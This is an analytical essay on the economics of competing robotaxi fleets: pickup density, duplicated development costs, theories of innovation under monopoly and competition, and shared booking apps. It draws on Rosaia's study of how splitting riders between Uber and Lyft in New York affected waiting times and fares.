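| City | Distance with one network | Distance with two | Extra pickup time at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 590 m | 830 m | 0.7 minutes |
| San Francisco | 850 m | 1,200 m | 1.1 minutes |
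| Phoenix | 1,340 m | 1,890 m | 1.7 minutes |
| Houston | 1,620 m | 2,290 m | 2.0 minutes |

Roads are longer than straight lines, so the true delays would be greater. But a company can shorten them by sending idle cars to where it expects requests, and a rider with both apps can take the closer car. A delay of a minute or two probably wouldn't stop robotaxis from spreading, but the company also pays for the extra distance its cars drive empty on every pickup. Researchers have measured the combined effect in New York, where Uber and Lyft divide the riders.

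Splitting riders between companies hurts shared trips more than solo ones, because a company has to find two people going the same way at about the same time. If 100 people request rides on one network, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If they are split evenly between two networks, there are 2,450. *Regulating Robotaxis* mentions that Lyft, which has the smaller network, mostly gave up on shared rides in 2023.

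The second company also needs its own maps of the city, depots and support staff. If a small city would bring in $30 million a year after the cost of running the cars, and these local overheads were $20 million, one company would make $10 million. Two that shared the riders equally would each lose $5 million. The risk of that loss could keep both away, so a city this size might get robotaxis sooner if the first company expected to have it to itself.

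However, the density calculation compares two half-sized fleets with one full-sized fleet, which is often the wrong comparison. Suppose Waymo has 8 idle cars per square kilometre and Tesla arrives with another 8. People who use only Waymo are still 177 metres from the nearest idle car on average, and people with both apps are now 125 metres from one. Riders lose out only if Waymo would otherwise have added those cars itself, which it couldn't have done soon in a city where it is short of vehicles. The density argument is much stronger against dividing an existing fleet, or against a newcomer whose arrival makes the first company stop expanding.

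### Paying for the same system several times

Each separate driving system has its own development cost. Wansley and Smith consider this upfront development the most important cost of a robotaxi service, and it is much the same for a given system whether it carries a million passengers or a billion. Cruise was costing about $2 billion a year before General Motors closed it (aranyamondal, 2024, *General Motors to abandon loss-making Cruise robotaxi venture*). If American robotaxis carried a billion passengers a year, a fifth of what Uber and Lyft carry now, one programme of that size would add $2 to the cost of each ride, and four would add $8. At the 26 million rides a year that Waymo was providing in August, one programme would add $77 to each ride.

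More worryingly, duplicated spending could keep every company from finishing a working system. Suppose investors will put $20 billion into self-driving cars before they lose patience, and a working system costs $10 billion to develop. Two companies could both succeed, but four that split the funding equally would each run out of money halfway.

Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, described something like this in October 2022, when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding their joint developer, Argo AI. According to Wessling (2022), in *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI’s shutdown*, he cited an estimate that the industry had invested more than $100 billion in cars that could drive without supervision, and said nobody had found a way to make money from them at scale. Argo had failed to attract other investors. Naughton and Raymunt (2022), in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo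 AI*, report that Ford expected to spend billions more and wait over five years for a return. Farley also said Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself. Volkswagen said that "focus and speed count" and that it was consolidating its development partnerships.

General Motors made the case most clearly when it decided to leave the robotaxi business. GM (2024) cited the time and money needed to expand Cruise, "along with an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

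Of the three car makers, only GM cited competition as a reason for leaving. Ford mostly cited the difficulty of the technology, and one of its executives said building a robotaxi was harder than putting a man on the moon. Ford would have faced that difficulty even with no rivals. GM's reason fits the argument better, because more competitors do reduce the profit a company can eventually expect. But GM was explaining a $10 billion disappointment to its shareholders a year after Cruise's serious accident, and it may have been more comfortable blaming a crowded market than Cruise's own mistakes.

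When a self-driving company closes, its funding doesn't necessarily go to its competitors, although the example with four underfunded companies assumes that if two closed, the other two would get their money. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by closing Cruise's robotaxi business, and it kept the savings. Ford planned to hire several hundred of Argo's roughly 2,000 employees, and was turning to simpler driver-assistance features. Some engineers may have gone to other robotaxi companies, but most of the money seems to have left the robotaxi industry. A merger between two developers could pool their staff and budgets, which these closures didn't do.

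### Expected profit as the reward for research

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large companies with some power over prices were responsible for much of the progress economists credited to competition. A company has to pay for research before it can earn anything from it. If rivals can copy the result immediately and push the price down to cost, the company never recovers what it spent, and a company that foresees this won't start the research. Igami (2019) quotes a blunt textbook version of this idea, in which monopoly is a necessary evil that we accept to get any research at all.

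This plausibly explains why Alphabet kept funding Waymo through more than a decade of losses. Alphabet presumably hoped for higher profits than an ordinary taxi company makes. A rule limiting robotaxi fares to running costs would have made the investment hard to justify.

But Schumpeter's argument is about the profits a company expects after it succeeds. Several companies can therefore research the same technology without any of them having a monopoly at the time, and a successful company doesn't need the whole market afterward. If a driving system costs 30 to develop and two successful companies can each expect to earn 35, both will develop one.

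Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued more specifically in 1982 that a monopolist will outspend a possible newcomer to get an invention first. Suppose the monopolist earns 100, but each company would earn 35 if the newcomer obtained a rival invention. Getting the invention first is worth 65 to the monopolist, the amount it would lose by sharing the market, but only 35 to the newcomer. The monopolist will therefore spend up to 65, which the newcomer can't profitably match. The same holds whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors would earn combined, which is usual because competitors cut prices.

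In Gilbert and Newbery's model, a monopolist has more reason to innovate than a newcomer, because it would otherwise lose a large part of its profit to the newcomer. Arrow's replacement effect seems to imply the opposite, but Arrow assumes that the monopolist keeps its old profit if it does nothing.

Advocates of large companies can use this to answer the objection that a dominant Waymo would grow lazy. But the answer works only while a credible newcomer threatens Waymo, because without one the monopolist in the example has no reason to spend the 65. Even with one, it may not need to spend much. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that in a race where the result of research is certain, a tiny lead can be enough to make the rival give up, and the leader can then behave like an ordinary monopolist.

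Two replies to Gilbert and Newbery weaken their result further:

- Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that it depends on the newcomer being unable to sell its patent. If it can, the monopolist should be willing to pay up to 65 for it, and the newcomer has much more reason to do the research.
- Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found that the result can reverse when nobody knows how long the research will take, because the replacement effect then makes the monopolist less eager to finish. In her model the monopolist invests less than the challenger and usually loses the race.

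Reinganum's assumption is closer to the history of self-driving cars, where even $10 billion didn't guarantee a working business. Also, no single patent would let Waymo shut everyone else out. It could more easily pre-empt a rival by filling a city with cars, so that any newcomer would start with few cars and long waits. That would speed up deployment in the city but not necessarily improve the driving system.

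### What happened to research in other industries

Theory points both ways, so we need evidence on which effect is larger. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 companies on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. They measured competition by profit margins, taking thin margins as a sign of strong competition. Successful inventions can also raise margins, so comparing margins with patents might not show which affected the other. They therefore also used policy changes that affected industries at different times, including Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market.

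Innovation followed an inverted U, rising with competition up to a point and then falling. The peak was near the median industry, where profit after the cost of capital was about 5% of sales. The preferred estimates imply that an industry with a 10% margin would produce over a third fewer citation-weighted patents than one at the peak.

Aghion and colleagues explain the inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation by how close companies are to each other in technology. Two equal competitors in a price war can escape it by inventing something better. A company that is far behind would only join the price war by catching up, so tougher competition gives it less reason to innovate. As competition increases, more industries end up with a leader and a follower, and this discouraging effect starts to outweigh the incentive to escape.

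It is hard to place robotaxis on this curve, because their margins are still negative or unknown. Waymo drives several times as many driverless miles as Tesla. If that reflects a large gap in technology, the prospect of a price war could discourage companies that are still behind, though Tesla doesn't seem discouraged yet. The study also can't be used to work out how many robotaxi companies there should be, because a market with two companies can be more competitive than one with five.

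Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, examined more directly what happens when a market loses its second company. Intel and AMD sold about 95% of the processors in personal computers. Goettler and Gordon fitted a model to the two companies' prices, chip quality, market shares and research from 1993 to 2004, then simulated the industry without AMD. In the simulation, chips improved 4.2% faster, but prices were 50% higher, which left consumers $12 billion a year worse off.

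Goettler and Gordon found that Intel would have innovated faster as a monopoly. Chips don't wear out, so Intel had to compete with the ones it had already sold, and 82% of computer purchases in 2004 were replacements. A monopolist could charge more for each upgrade, which made better chips more profitable. With enough first-time buyers, however, Intel and AMD together would have innovated faster than a monopoly. This matters for robotaxis because most potential customers have never taken one.

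A robotaxi ride isn't durable, so Waymo doesn't compete with the rides it sold last year, but it does compete with the cars people already own. That competition might push a monopolist to keep improving, much as old computers pushed Intel, though Goettler and Gordon's model doesn't show how strong the pressure would be. When they simulated chips that lost their quality sooner, research fell whether there was one company or two, and it fell faster with two.

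Their figures also undermine the complaint that competitors duplicate research. In the simulations, Intel and AMD together invested an average of $830 million a quarter, while a monopolist invested $1.67 billion, twice as much, for a 4.2% gain in speed. The two companies could spend less partly because the one behind could learn from the one ahead. If robotaxi developers learn from each other to a similar degree, perhaps by hiring each other's engineers, two programmes needn't cost twice as much as one to make the same progress.

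### Hard drives and mergers

In the hard drive industry, the incentive Arrow described was stronger than the one Gilbert and Newbery described. Makers repeatedly had to move to smaller disks. About half of the existing companies never did, and the rest moved about two years later than newcomers. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) modelled the industry from 1981 to 1998 and removed each incentive in turn to see how the timing changed. Existing companies had a strong motive to pre-empt newcomers and could develop the new drives more cheaply, but reluctance to replace their own products still explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between them and the newcomers.

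Igami's 2013 draft of the study also simulated policies that limited competition. A ban on foreign drives slowed innovation and hurt consumers. Broad patents sometimes made society better off overall, but because fewer companies paid to develop the same thing, not because innovation increased. This gives the fixed-cost argument some support. Limiting the number of robotaxi developers might save society money, even if driving systems improved no faster.

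The same industry went from about a dozen companies to three through mergers between 1996 and 2016. Igami and Kosuke Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, found that adding a second and third company increased the incentive to do research, but further companies made little difference. They concluded that blocking mergers once only three companies remain was about the right policy. They also allowed for the possibility that easier mergers encourage new companies to enter in the hope of being bought.

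A company that buys a rival may stop developing the rival's technology. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma found that drug companies were less likely to continue a project they had acquired when it overlapped with a drug they already sold. They estimated that 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample served to eliminate a future competitor. A robotaxi company that bought a rival with a different set of sensors might similarly close the rival's programme to avoid competition or save money.

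If the hard-drive results apply to robotaxis, a country with six developers could lose two or three without much harm to research. Merging any two of Waymo, Tesla and Zoox would be harder to defend, unless developers such as Wayve and Baidu are close enough to selling the same service in America to count as competitors.

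## The case for rival fleets on shared booking apps

Two self-driving companies could avoid splitting a city's riders without merging if both took bookings through shared apps. They would still compete on safety and cost, while riders would get the short waits that come with one large pool of cars. *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium* (Rosaia, 2024) estimates that in New York, 15% of drivers' hours are wasted because Uber and Lyft run separate networks.

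Among supporters of shared booking apps, Uber wants many fleets on its own app, while Wansley and Smith want rules that make it easier for riders to reach any fleet through an app of their choice.

### Uber's app or anyone's

On Uber's results call in August 2026, Khosrowshahi compared self-driving to the market for AI models, with many systems and no single winner, according to Platform Aeronaut. He expects most of the value to go to the company that brings in the customers. To help this happen, Uber is spending $10 billion over several years on vehicles, depots and stakes in developers. It also collects driving data that partners can use to train their systems. It wants robotaxis in 28 cities by 2028, up from seven in August, and its partners have committed about 120,000 vehicles.

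Most of those vehicles are not yet on the road. Excluding Waymo's cars, Uber had fewer than 200 robotaxis giving paid rides in the United States in August, and no partner besides Waymo had more than 100 cars on the app.

It is in Uber's commercial interest to be the app that all these suppliers need. Suppose a ride sells for $15 and costs a fleet $9 to provide. If five similar fleets depend on one app for riders, the app can make them compete on price and keep most of the $6 difference. The owner of a single outstanding fleet that riders can reach through five apps would keep most of that money instead. Uber's plan would preserve competition between driving systems, but it could leave riders with little choice of where to book.

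In *Regulating Robotaxis*, Wansley and Smith propose three rules to keep the whole market open. The first is open entry, which would let any company that satisfies the safety regulator start a service with as many cars as it likes. Companies could also sell each other's rides using common data formats. California already separates safety approval from permission to charge passengers. Investors in a challenger to Waymo need to know that the company will be allowed to compete for the whole market, and a cap on vehicles would prevent it from doing so. Wansley and Smith concede that open entry would also let an established company flood a city with cars to keep others out.

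Their second rule concerns subscriptions, which Waymo already offers for teenagers. Suppose Waymo covers a whole city and a newcomer covers only the centre. Someone who pays by the trip can use the newcomer downtown and Waymo elsewhere, but someone who has already paid Waymo for the month has no reason to use the newcomer. Wansley and Smith would allow subscriptions as long as riders can cancel at any time and get a refund for the unused part. This helps riders who are ready to leave Waymo altogether, but it does much less for those who still need Waymo for trips outside the centre.

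The third rule would let riders book competing networks through one app. Small companies could choose whether to offer their rides through other apps, while dominant ones might have to. Finland already requires transport companies to open their schedules and prices to outside apps, but the European Commission has largely abandoned a similar plan.

A regulator would have to decide which companies are dominant. Waymo runs nearly all of America's robotaxis but receives only about 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco. If the regulator also counted rides with human drivers, the duty would apply to Uber first. Wansley and Smith also suggest that riders' own AI agents could soon compare and book rides for them. That would give riders much of the same choice without a new rule, if the companies let the agents use their apps.

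### What changes when nobody drives

Many drivers choose to use both Uber and Lyft, so the companies share them without any agreement. A robotaxi owner instead decides for its whole fleet. One contract can put a thousand cars on a new app, and the end of that contract can remove them all. The app can't then win the cars back one at a time with bonuses, as it can with drivers.

A company's decision to put its fleet on a shared app depends partly on the fleet's size. Few people will keep an app that offers long waits, so a small fleet gains a lot from joining a busy app. Zoox, for example, planned to join Uber's app by the end of 2026. A company with a thousand cars in a city can offer short waits on its own, and sharing would help its smaller rivals do the same. The largest fleets therefore have the least reason to join a shared network, even though they would add the most to it.

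### The busiest hour

Supporters of shared apps usually want human drivers on them as well as robotaxis. Truslow and Higgins (2026) argue for this in *Shared Roadways*, written for the Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation, with funding from Lyft. They reason that a fixed fleet cannot match demand that varies from hour to hour.

Suppose people in a city want 1,200 rides an hour during the two busiest hours of the day, 600 an hour during the next 14, and 200 an hour for eight hours overnight, for a total of 12,400 rides a day. If each robotaxi can make two trips an hour, ignoring charging and cleaning, a company could buy 600 cars, enough for the busiest hours, or 300, enough for the rest of the day.

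| Robotaxis | Robotaxi rides a day | Rides per car | Share of capacity used | Rides left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12,400 | 41 in every two cars | 43% | 0 |
| 300 | 11,200 | 37 | 78% | 1,200 |

A fleet of 600 cars averages about 21 rides per car a day, but the second 300 cars add only 1,200 rides, or four each. If owning, insuring and parking a car costs $60 a day, each of those added rides costs $15 before electricity and cleaning. A human driver who would do the job for $12 is cheaper, and the app pays the driver nothing for the other 22 hours of the day. An app with both robotaxis and human drivers can serve everyone with 300 robotaxis. A company with only robotaxis has to buy another 300 cars for those few added rides or turn away half of its riders at the busiest time.

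This depends heavily on the price of the cars. If each car's fixed cost fell to $30 a day, and electricity and cleaning cost $3 a ride, the extra robotaxis would cost $10.50 a ride and drivers would lose the busiest hours too. Human drivers are therefore most useful to a shared app while robotaxis are expensive.

Truslow and Higgins expect the mix of human drivers and robotaxis to last, and point out that cash machines and self-service checkouts never fully replaced bank tellers and cashiers. But tellers and cashiers remain partly because they handle transactions the machines can't. Human drivers have a similar advantage on trips outside a robotaxi's service area, and that advantage will shrink as driving systems improve.

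A robotaxi company with its own app has other ways to handle peak demand. It can charge more at busy times, which persuades some people to travel later and, as Wansley and Smith note, helps pay for extra cars. Riders can also open Uber when no robotaxi is free. This lets a company like Waymo benefit from Uber's flexible supply of drivers without sharing an app, although riders who regularly have to switch may stop checking Waymo first.

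### Why an operator might want its own riders

Platform Aeronaut infers from Waymo's behaviour that the company wants to own both the relationship with riders and the data. The main issue is probably data about demand, which an outside app is more likely to keep than driving data. Demand data can show where people looked for a car and didn't get one, or which fares made them give up, and it helps an operator decide better where to send its cars and build its next depot. Waymo collects driving data either way, because its cars' sensors record the same street whichever app takes the booking.

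The company whose app riders use also influences who gets the next trip. Uber can send a Waymo, a Zoox or a human driver, while Waymo's own app sends only Waymos. A company that has spent years persuading people to trust its cars won't want another company's app to offer them a cheaper alternative on every trip. Waymo also has reason to be wary of Uber because Uber is investing in Waymo's competitors and helping to train their systems.

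These are good reasons for Waymo to stay independent, but most of them aren't benefits to riders. The best argument from the public's point of view is that Waymo might spend less on making its network popular if a regulator would force it to share the network as soon as it became popular. Wansley and Smith's exemption for smaller companies reduces this problem, but a company that hopes to become dominant would still take the future duty to share into account.

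### Waymo's cars on Uber

The most direct test of sharing was in Phoenix, where Uber began offering Waymo's cars in October 2023 while Waymo continued to sell rides through its own app. Platform Aeronaut reports that the arrangement wound down in the summer of 2026.

In Austin and Atlanta, an exclusive contract makes Waymo's cars available only through Uber, not through Lyft or Waymo's own app. Riders can book a robotaxi or a human driver in one app, but this is hardly an open network. Waymo plans to end the exclusivity in January 2028, and Platform Aeronaut expects it to then operate on its own. Waymo could instead offer the same cars through both Uber and its own app, which would be closer to what Wansley and Smith want, but its departure from Uber in Phoenix makes this seem less likely.

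Khosrowshahi told investors in May 2025 that the average Waymo on Uber in Austin completed more trips a day than 99% of Uber's drivers there. That isn't surprising, since a robotaxi can work most of the day and night and many drivers work part-time, so a comparison with other Waymos is more useful. Platform Aeronaut cites reports that each car on Uber makes 25–30 trips a day, more than on Waymo's own app. Its figures for Waymo as a whole, about 500,000 rides a week and 3,800 cars, work out to 19 trips per car per day. The California ride counts for September suggest about 22. Cars on Uber may therefore make 15% to 60% more trips.

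Some of that advantage may exist only because the fleets on Uber are small. With a few hundred robotaxis and far more riders, Uber can keep the robotaxis busy and leave the remaining trips to drivers. This would be harder with several thousand robotaxis.

Platform Aeronaut sees Waymo's plan to leave Uber, the app that keeps its cars busiest, as a sign of how highly Waymo values its relationship with riders. But Waymo may not be giving up much money. If Uber keeps 20% of each fare, a car needs 25% more rides on Uber to bring Waymo the same revenue, and slightly more to cover the extra electricity and wear. An increase from 22 rides a day to 27.5, the middle of the reported range, is exactly 25%.

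Uber has made more progress in Dubai with its plan to work with many developers. When Baidu's driverless cars joined its app there, publicity for the launch described the service as the world's first autonomous network with several partners. Uber controls the booking in Dubai, so the service can test whether one app can manage cars from several developers, but not whether competing apps would share them. The Uber subsidiary that holds a Las Vegas permit also relies on two developers, Zoox and Motional.

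### What models say about sharing

*Competitive ride-sourcing market with a third-party integrator* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2020) models an app like Baidu Maps, which lets people in China order cars from several ride-hailing companies. Each car in the model belongs to one company, which fits robotaxis better than it fits drivers who use two apps. The companies set their own fares, and the shared app sends the nearest idle car from any of them.

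Sharing increased both the number of rides and total welfare (riders' gains plus companies' profits), as long as the app's commission was low enough. In one example, Zhou and colleagues divided 20,000 cars among a growing number of companies. The number of rides kept rising with a shared app, but with separate apps it rose at first, because competition lowered fares, and then fell as waits got longer.

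Sharing didn't always increase profits. When cars were scarce, it shortened waits enough to attract many more riders, and the companies earned more. When cars were plentiful, waits were already short, so sharing mainly pushed fares down. Small companies gained the most, and the largest could lose. Companies' plans so far fit this pattern, with Zoox planning to join Uber and Waymo planning to leave.

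The model holds the number of cars fixed, so it can't show whether lower profits would lead companies to buy fewer cars. It also assigns the nearest car regardless of fare. If riders could choose the cheapest car instead, competition would probably be stronger, and large companies would have even less reason to join.

Lian and van Ryzin (2025) added human drivers in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*. Their model has a fixed fleet of robotaxis, a flexible pool of drivers, uncertain demand and economies of density. They compared four markets, with one robotaxi supplier or several, and with robotaxis and drivers on the same app or separate ones.

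Robotaxis were cheaper to run than human-driven cars, but only a common app guaranteed lower fares than in a market without robotaxis. Fares could rise if a single robotaxi supplier ran its own app and drivers responded strongly to changes in pay. A likely explanation is that robotaxis take much of the steady business, so many drivers leave and the remaining human network gets slower and more expensive. The robotaxi company can then charge more too. Competing robotaxi suppliers charged less than a monopoly in every case.

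This result supports having both competing fleets and a shared booking app. It also suggests that the app should include human drivers as well as robotaxis. San Francisco resembles the worst case in some ways, since Waymo runs its own app and has few robotaxi rivals, but Waymo's share of rides is probably still too small to push out most human drivers.

*On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms* analyses a problem specific to apps that use both robotaxis and human drivers. Drivers need enough work to stay on the app, so the app may give them trips that idle robotaxis could have taken. In the city with 300 robotaxis described above, the 300 drivers who cover the busiest hours get only four rides a day each. If they won't work for fewer than 12, the app has to move 2,400 rides a day to them from the robotaxis, and each robotaxi drops from 37 rides a day to 29. A robotaxi owner that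 expects this will supply fewer cars.

In that model, an open app can do arbitrarily worse than a single company that controls both the app and the robotaxis. A contract that commits the app to using the robotaxis enough can fix this. With such a contract, an open app is more efficient than one that leases its robotaxis or has no human drivers. The problem doesn't seem to have affected Waymo's cars on Uber, perhaps because there are still too few of them to leave human drivers short of work.

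### What models say about competing fleets

Whether robotaxis benefit the companies that get them is a separate question from app sharing. Siddiq and Taylor's *Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2022) models two competing apps that choose their fares, drivers' pay and number of robotaxis. The results depend on what a robotaxi costs and who owns it.

| Owner and cost of robotaxis | Apps' profits | Riders and drivers combined | Everyone combined |
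|---|---|---|---|
| Apps own them, low cost | Rise | Gain | Gain |
| Apps own them, high cost | Fall | Lose | Lose |
| Individuals own them, low cost | Fall | Gain | Gain |
| Individuals own them, high cost | Rise | Lose | Gain |

The effect of car costs on ride-hailing profits can depend on who owns the cars. UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren't Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* explains why owning expensive cars can backfire for the apps. An app that has committed to a fleet cuts fares to fill it, its rival does the same, and revenue can fall by more than the apps save on drivers. When individuals own the cars, cheap cars threaten profits because either app can quickly call in more of them and start a price war.

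Uber doesn't plan to own most of its robotaxis, but it has promised to buy some and has helped partners commit to others. Siddiq said earlier partnerships resembled company ownership, because somebody had to choose the number of cars before seeing the demand. If that is also true of Uber's current deals, having many partners won't protect Uber from a price war with Lyft or Waymo while the cars are expensive.

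Turan and Alizadeh (2020), in *Competition in Electric Autonomous Mobility on Demand Systems*, modelled two robotaxi companies with identical costs. Each company sets its fares and decides where to send and charge its electric cars. Using taxi trips in Manhattan on one afternoon in 2019, they found that replacing a monopoly with two companies lowered average fares by 20% and increased rides by 44%. Each company earned 43% less than the monopolist, while riders' total gain doubled.

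Those figures depend on the assumption that many riders prefer one company to the other. When Turan and Alizadeh assumed that riders cared only about price, fares fell by 89% and profits disappeared. Under the assumptions behind their first result, a second company would add at least 25% to the number of rides even if it charged the monopolist's fare, because it would attract people who didn't like the first company. More than half of the 44% increase therefore doesn't depend on cheaper rides.

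The calculation behind these figures does not include waiting times, so it leaves out the main drawback of splitting a network, which is longer waits. Turan and Alizadeh also ran a simulation with random requests, but its average waits were only five to seven seconds, far shorter than any real service could offer. Their results are best read as an estimate of what competition could do if splitting the network did not lengthen waits, which is roughly what a shared app tries to achieve.

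In *Evolution of Ride Services*, Noh, Tunca and Xu studied competition between a ride-hailing company with human drivers and a robotaxi company that runs its own service. In larger markets, the ride-hailing company often had more customers, higher profits and shorter waits, even when its costs were higher. The robotaxi company's arrival could reduce the total number of vehicles and make people wait longer. If riders were impatient and the robotaxis expensive, society could end up worse off despite the added competition. Uber still has more riders than Waymo in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but Waymo has been short of cars for most of its history, so its smaller share is weak evidence of which kind of company will do better there.

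## New York: what splitting riders between Uber and Lyft costs and saves

The best measurement of the effects of splitting riders between companies comes from New York. Rosaia's 2025 paper in Econometrica uses data from 2019, when Uber and Lyft together provided more than 15 million rides a month in the city. It estimates how much waiting and empty driving would disappear if every rider could reach every car. The cars had human drivers, but the question also applies to robotaxi companies that share a city.

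### Empty cars and separate apps

From mid-May to mid-July 2019, Rosaia collected quotes from the two apps at a dense grid of points across Manhattan and large parts of Brooklyn, Queens and the Bronx, an area with about 75% of the city's rides. Rosaia sent a request from each point every few seconds, as if a rider had opened the app there, and the company's server returned a fare, an expected wait and the positions of the eight nearest available drivers. Drivers disappeared from the data when they accepted a ride or stopped work, so Rosaia could calculate how long they had been idle. The rest of their working time came from the city's trip records.

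On average, each square kilometre had 42 working drivers, of whom 22 were carrying a passenger, 5 were on their way to one and 15 were waiting for a request. Utilisation was 53%.

Rosaia calls the companies Platform 1 and Platform 2, but their market shares of 75% and 25% match Uber's and Lyft's. Riders waited 3.7 minutes for a Lyft and 3.4 for an Uber, and paid about the same fare. Lyft's smaller size affected its drivers more than its riders. Dividing the number of idle drivers by hourly rides gives about 16 idle minutes per Lyft ride and 10 per Uber ride, so Lyft needed more spare drivers per ride to keep its waits close to Uber's. A robotaxi company in Lyft's position would have to pay for that idle time itself.

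Drivers could have undone much of the split by keeping both apps open. About half of them gave rides for both companies in July 2019, but few were available to both at once. Rosaia looked for pairs of tracks, one in each app, that followed the same path at the same time, and only 4.5% of drivers matched. Even that share may be too high, because the same test matched 1.7% of drivers within a single app, where two tracks always belong to different people. Running both apps generally took two phones or paid software, and drivers who turned down too many requests lost benefits. Drivers also waited only about ten minutes between rides, so they had little to gain from running both.

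Fossett, Luca and Xu (2025), in *Leaving Money on the Dashboard*, found that only 16.1% of people who opened either the Uber or Lyft app also opened the other. They estimate that the small effort of comparing prices adds over $300 million a year to the two companies' bookings in New York. That is about 6% of the total, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop?* If a second quote takes a minute to get and riders value their time at $28.80 an hour, they should compare prices 97% of the time. Their time would have to be worth $209 an hour to explain how rarely they do.

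Some of the empty driving would happen even with a single network. On weekday mornings, about 1,700 more riders an hour travel into Midtown than out of it, so many drivers have to leave without a passenger whichever company they work for. A city also needs some idle cars so that riders don't wait long. Rosaia built a model to separate this unavoidable idleness from the waste caused by having two networks.

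### How the model works

The model has four parts:

1. Riders choose between Uber, Lyft and some other way to travel. Rosaia estimated how much they care about fares and waits from the way the companies' shares of rides changed from hour to hour. Riders would pay about $55 to avoid an hour of waiting in the evening rush, but only $13 late at night. If both companies raise fares by 10%, total rides fall by about 6%, a figure that Rosaia took from earlier research.
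2. Each request goes to the nearest idle driver on the app that the rider used. The wait is roughly proportional to the density of idle drivers raised to the power −0.67, so halving their number lengthens the wait by 59%. This is a bigger penalty than the 41% that the formula for randomly scattered cars gives.
3. Drivers decide whether to work, for which company and where to wait, taking into account where each ride is likely to leave them. New drivers keep joining until it is no longer worthwhile, so drivers as a group end up no better or worse off in any of the simulations.
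4. Companies set fares and drivers' pay for each route and each hour of the week, anticipating how riders and drivers will respond. Actual fares were lower than they would have been if the companies cared only about profit, so Rosaia's companies also give some weight to riders' benefit.

Network splitting enters the model through a count of drivers:

working drivers = idle on Uber + idle on Lyft + on the way to a rider or carrying one

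With interoperability, every idle driver is available on both apps, so a single pool replaces the first two terms:

working drivers = idle on both apps + on the way to a rider or carrying one

If riders could use both companies' drivers, each rider could reach 15 idle drivers per square kilometre at the average densities in the data, up from 5.6 for Lyft's riders and 9.6 for Uber's. If the number of idle drivers stayed the same, waits would fall by about half for Lyft's riders and a quarter for Uber's. In the simulations, waits fall by only about 10%, because the companies use most of the gain to provide a similar number of rides with fewer drivers.

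### A merger compared with interoperability

Rosaia estimates that separate networks and market power (the companies' ability to price rides above cost) together cost $176 million a year and waste 21% of the traffic drivers generate. In the 2024 draft, the estimate of wasted traffic was 24%, with 15 percentage points from separate networks and 9 from market power.

Rosaia then simulated two ways of joining the networks, one in which Uber buys Lyft and one in which the companies stay independent but become interoperable. The table uses the published results where available and takes the remaining details from the draft, whose figures differ slightly. Riders' benefit is the most they would have paid for their rides minus what they paid.

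| Change from 2019 | Merger | Interoperability | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic from drivers | −8% | −6% | Published |
| Riders' benefit per year | −$77 million | +$63 million | Published |
| Fares | +4% | −1% | Draft |
| Number of rides | −1.7% | +1.5% | Draft |
| Waiting time | −9% | −10% | Draft |
| Companies' combined profits per year | +$155 million | +$43 million | Draft |

Both changes make cars easier to find and keep drivers busier, but they differ mainly in who gets the savings. The merged company has no rival to undercut it, so it keeps the savings and also raises fares. Independent companies still compete, so they pass some of the savings on to riders. The study area had roughly 135 million rides a year, so riders lose about half a dollar per ride under the merger and gain about as much if the companies stay independent.

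In the draft, the merger made society $72 million a year better off because the company gained more than riders lost. But this assumed that the merged company would hold fares down as much as Uber did in 2019. If it cared slightly more about profit, the merger caused a net loss, which reached $295 million a year if it cared only about profit. Rosaia suggests that companies may hold fares down to win new customers or avoid attention from regulators. A monopolist would have less need to win customers, and fares in Singapore did rise after Uber sold its business there to Grab. The published estimate of riders' losses, $77 million, is therefore more likely too low than too high.

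The results for interoperability changed much less when Rosaia varied the companies' restraint. The bigger uncertainty is whether Uber and Lyft would agree to interoperability. In the draft, it raises their combined profits by $43 million, but Uber's profits could still fall if Lyft's rose by more than that. Uber also already restricts outside services that compare its prices with rivals'.

One solution, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) propose in *Quantifying the uneven efficiency benefits of ridesharing market integration*, is to divide the savings by Shapley value. Each company's share is the amount it adds to the total savings, averaged over every order in which the companies could join. Suppose one company could save 60 hours of driving on its own, another could save 10, and together they could save 90. The larger company adds 60 if it joins first and 80 if it joins second, so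 its share is the average, 70. The smaller company gets the other 20. Each gets 10 hours more than it could save alone, which gives the larger company a reason to take part.

### Why quiet areas gain most

Pooling the networks saved the most driving in the outer parts of the city. In the Bronx, Lyft had only 2.5 idle drivers per square kilometre. Its drivers there spent about 25 minutes idle for each ride and carried passengers 34% of the time, compared with 13 minutes and 51% in Lower Manhattan.

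Pooling cars shortens pickups most where cars are sparse, as the formula for randomly scattered cars suggests. In Lower Manhattan, a merger creates market power but saves little, so fares rise the most there. In quieter areas, a merger makes each ride cheaper to provide, and even a monopolist passes on part of the saving. Riders in these areas still lose from a merger, but less than riders in Manhattan, and they gain the most from interoperability.

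Waymo's fleets are even sparser. If a quarter of its cars are idle, it has about 0.35 idle cars per square kilometre in San Francisco and 0.7 in Los Angeles. So separate robotaxi networks would probably waste a larger share of their cars' time than Uber and Lyft did in New York, and could save a lot by pooling their fleets.

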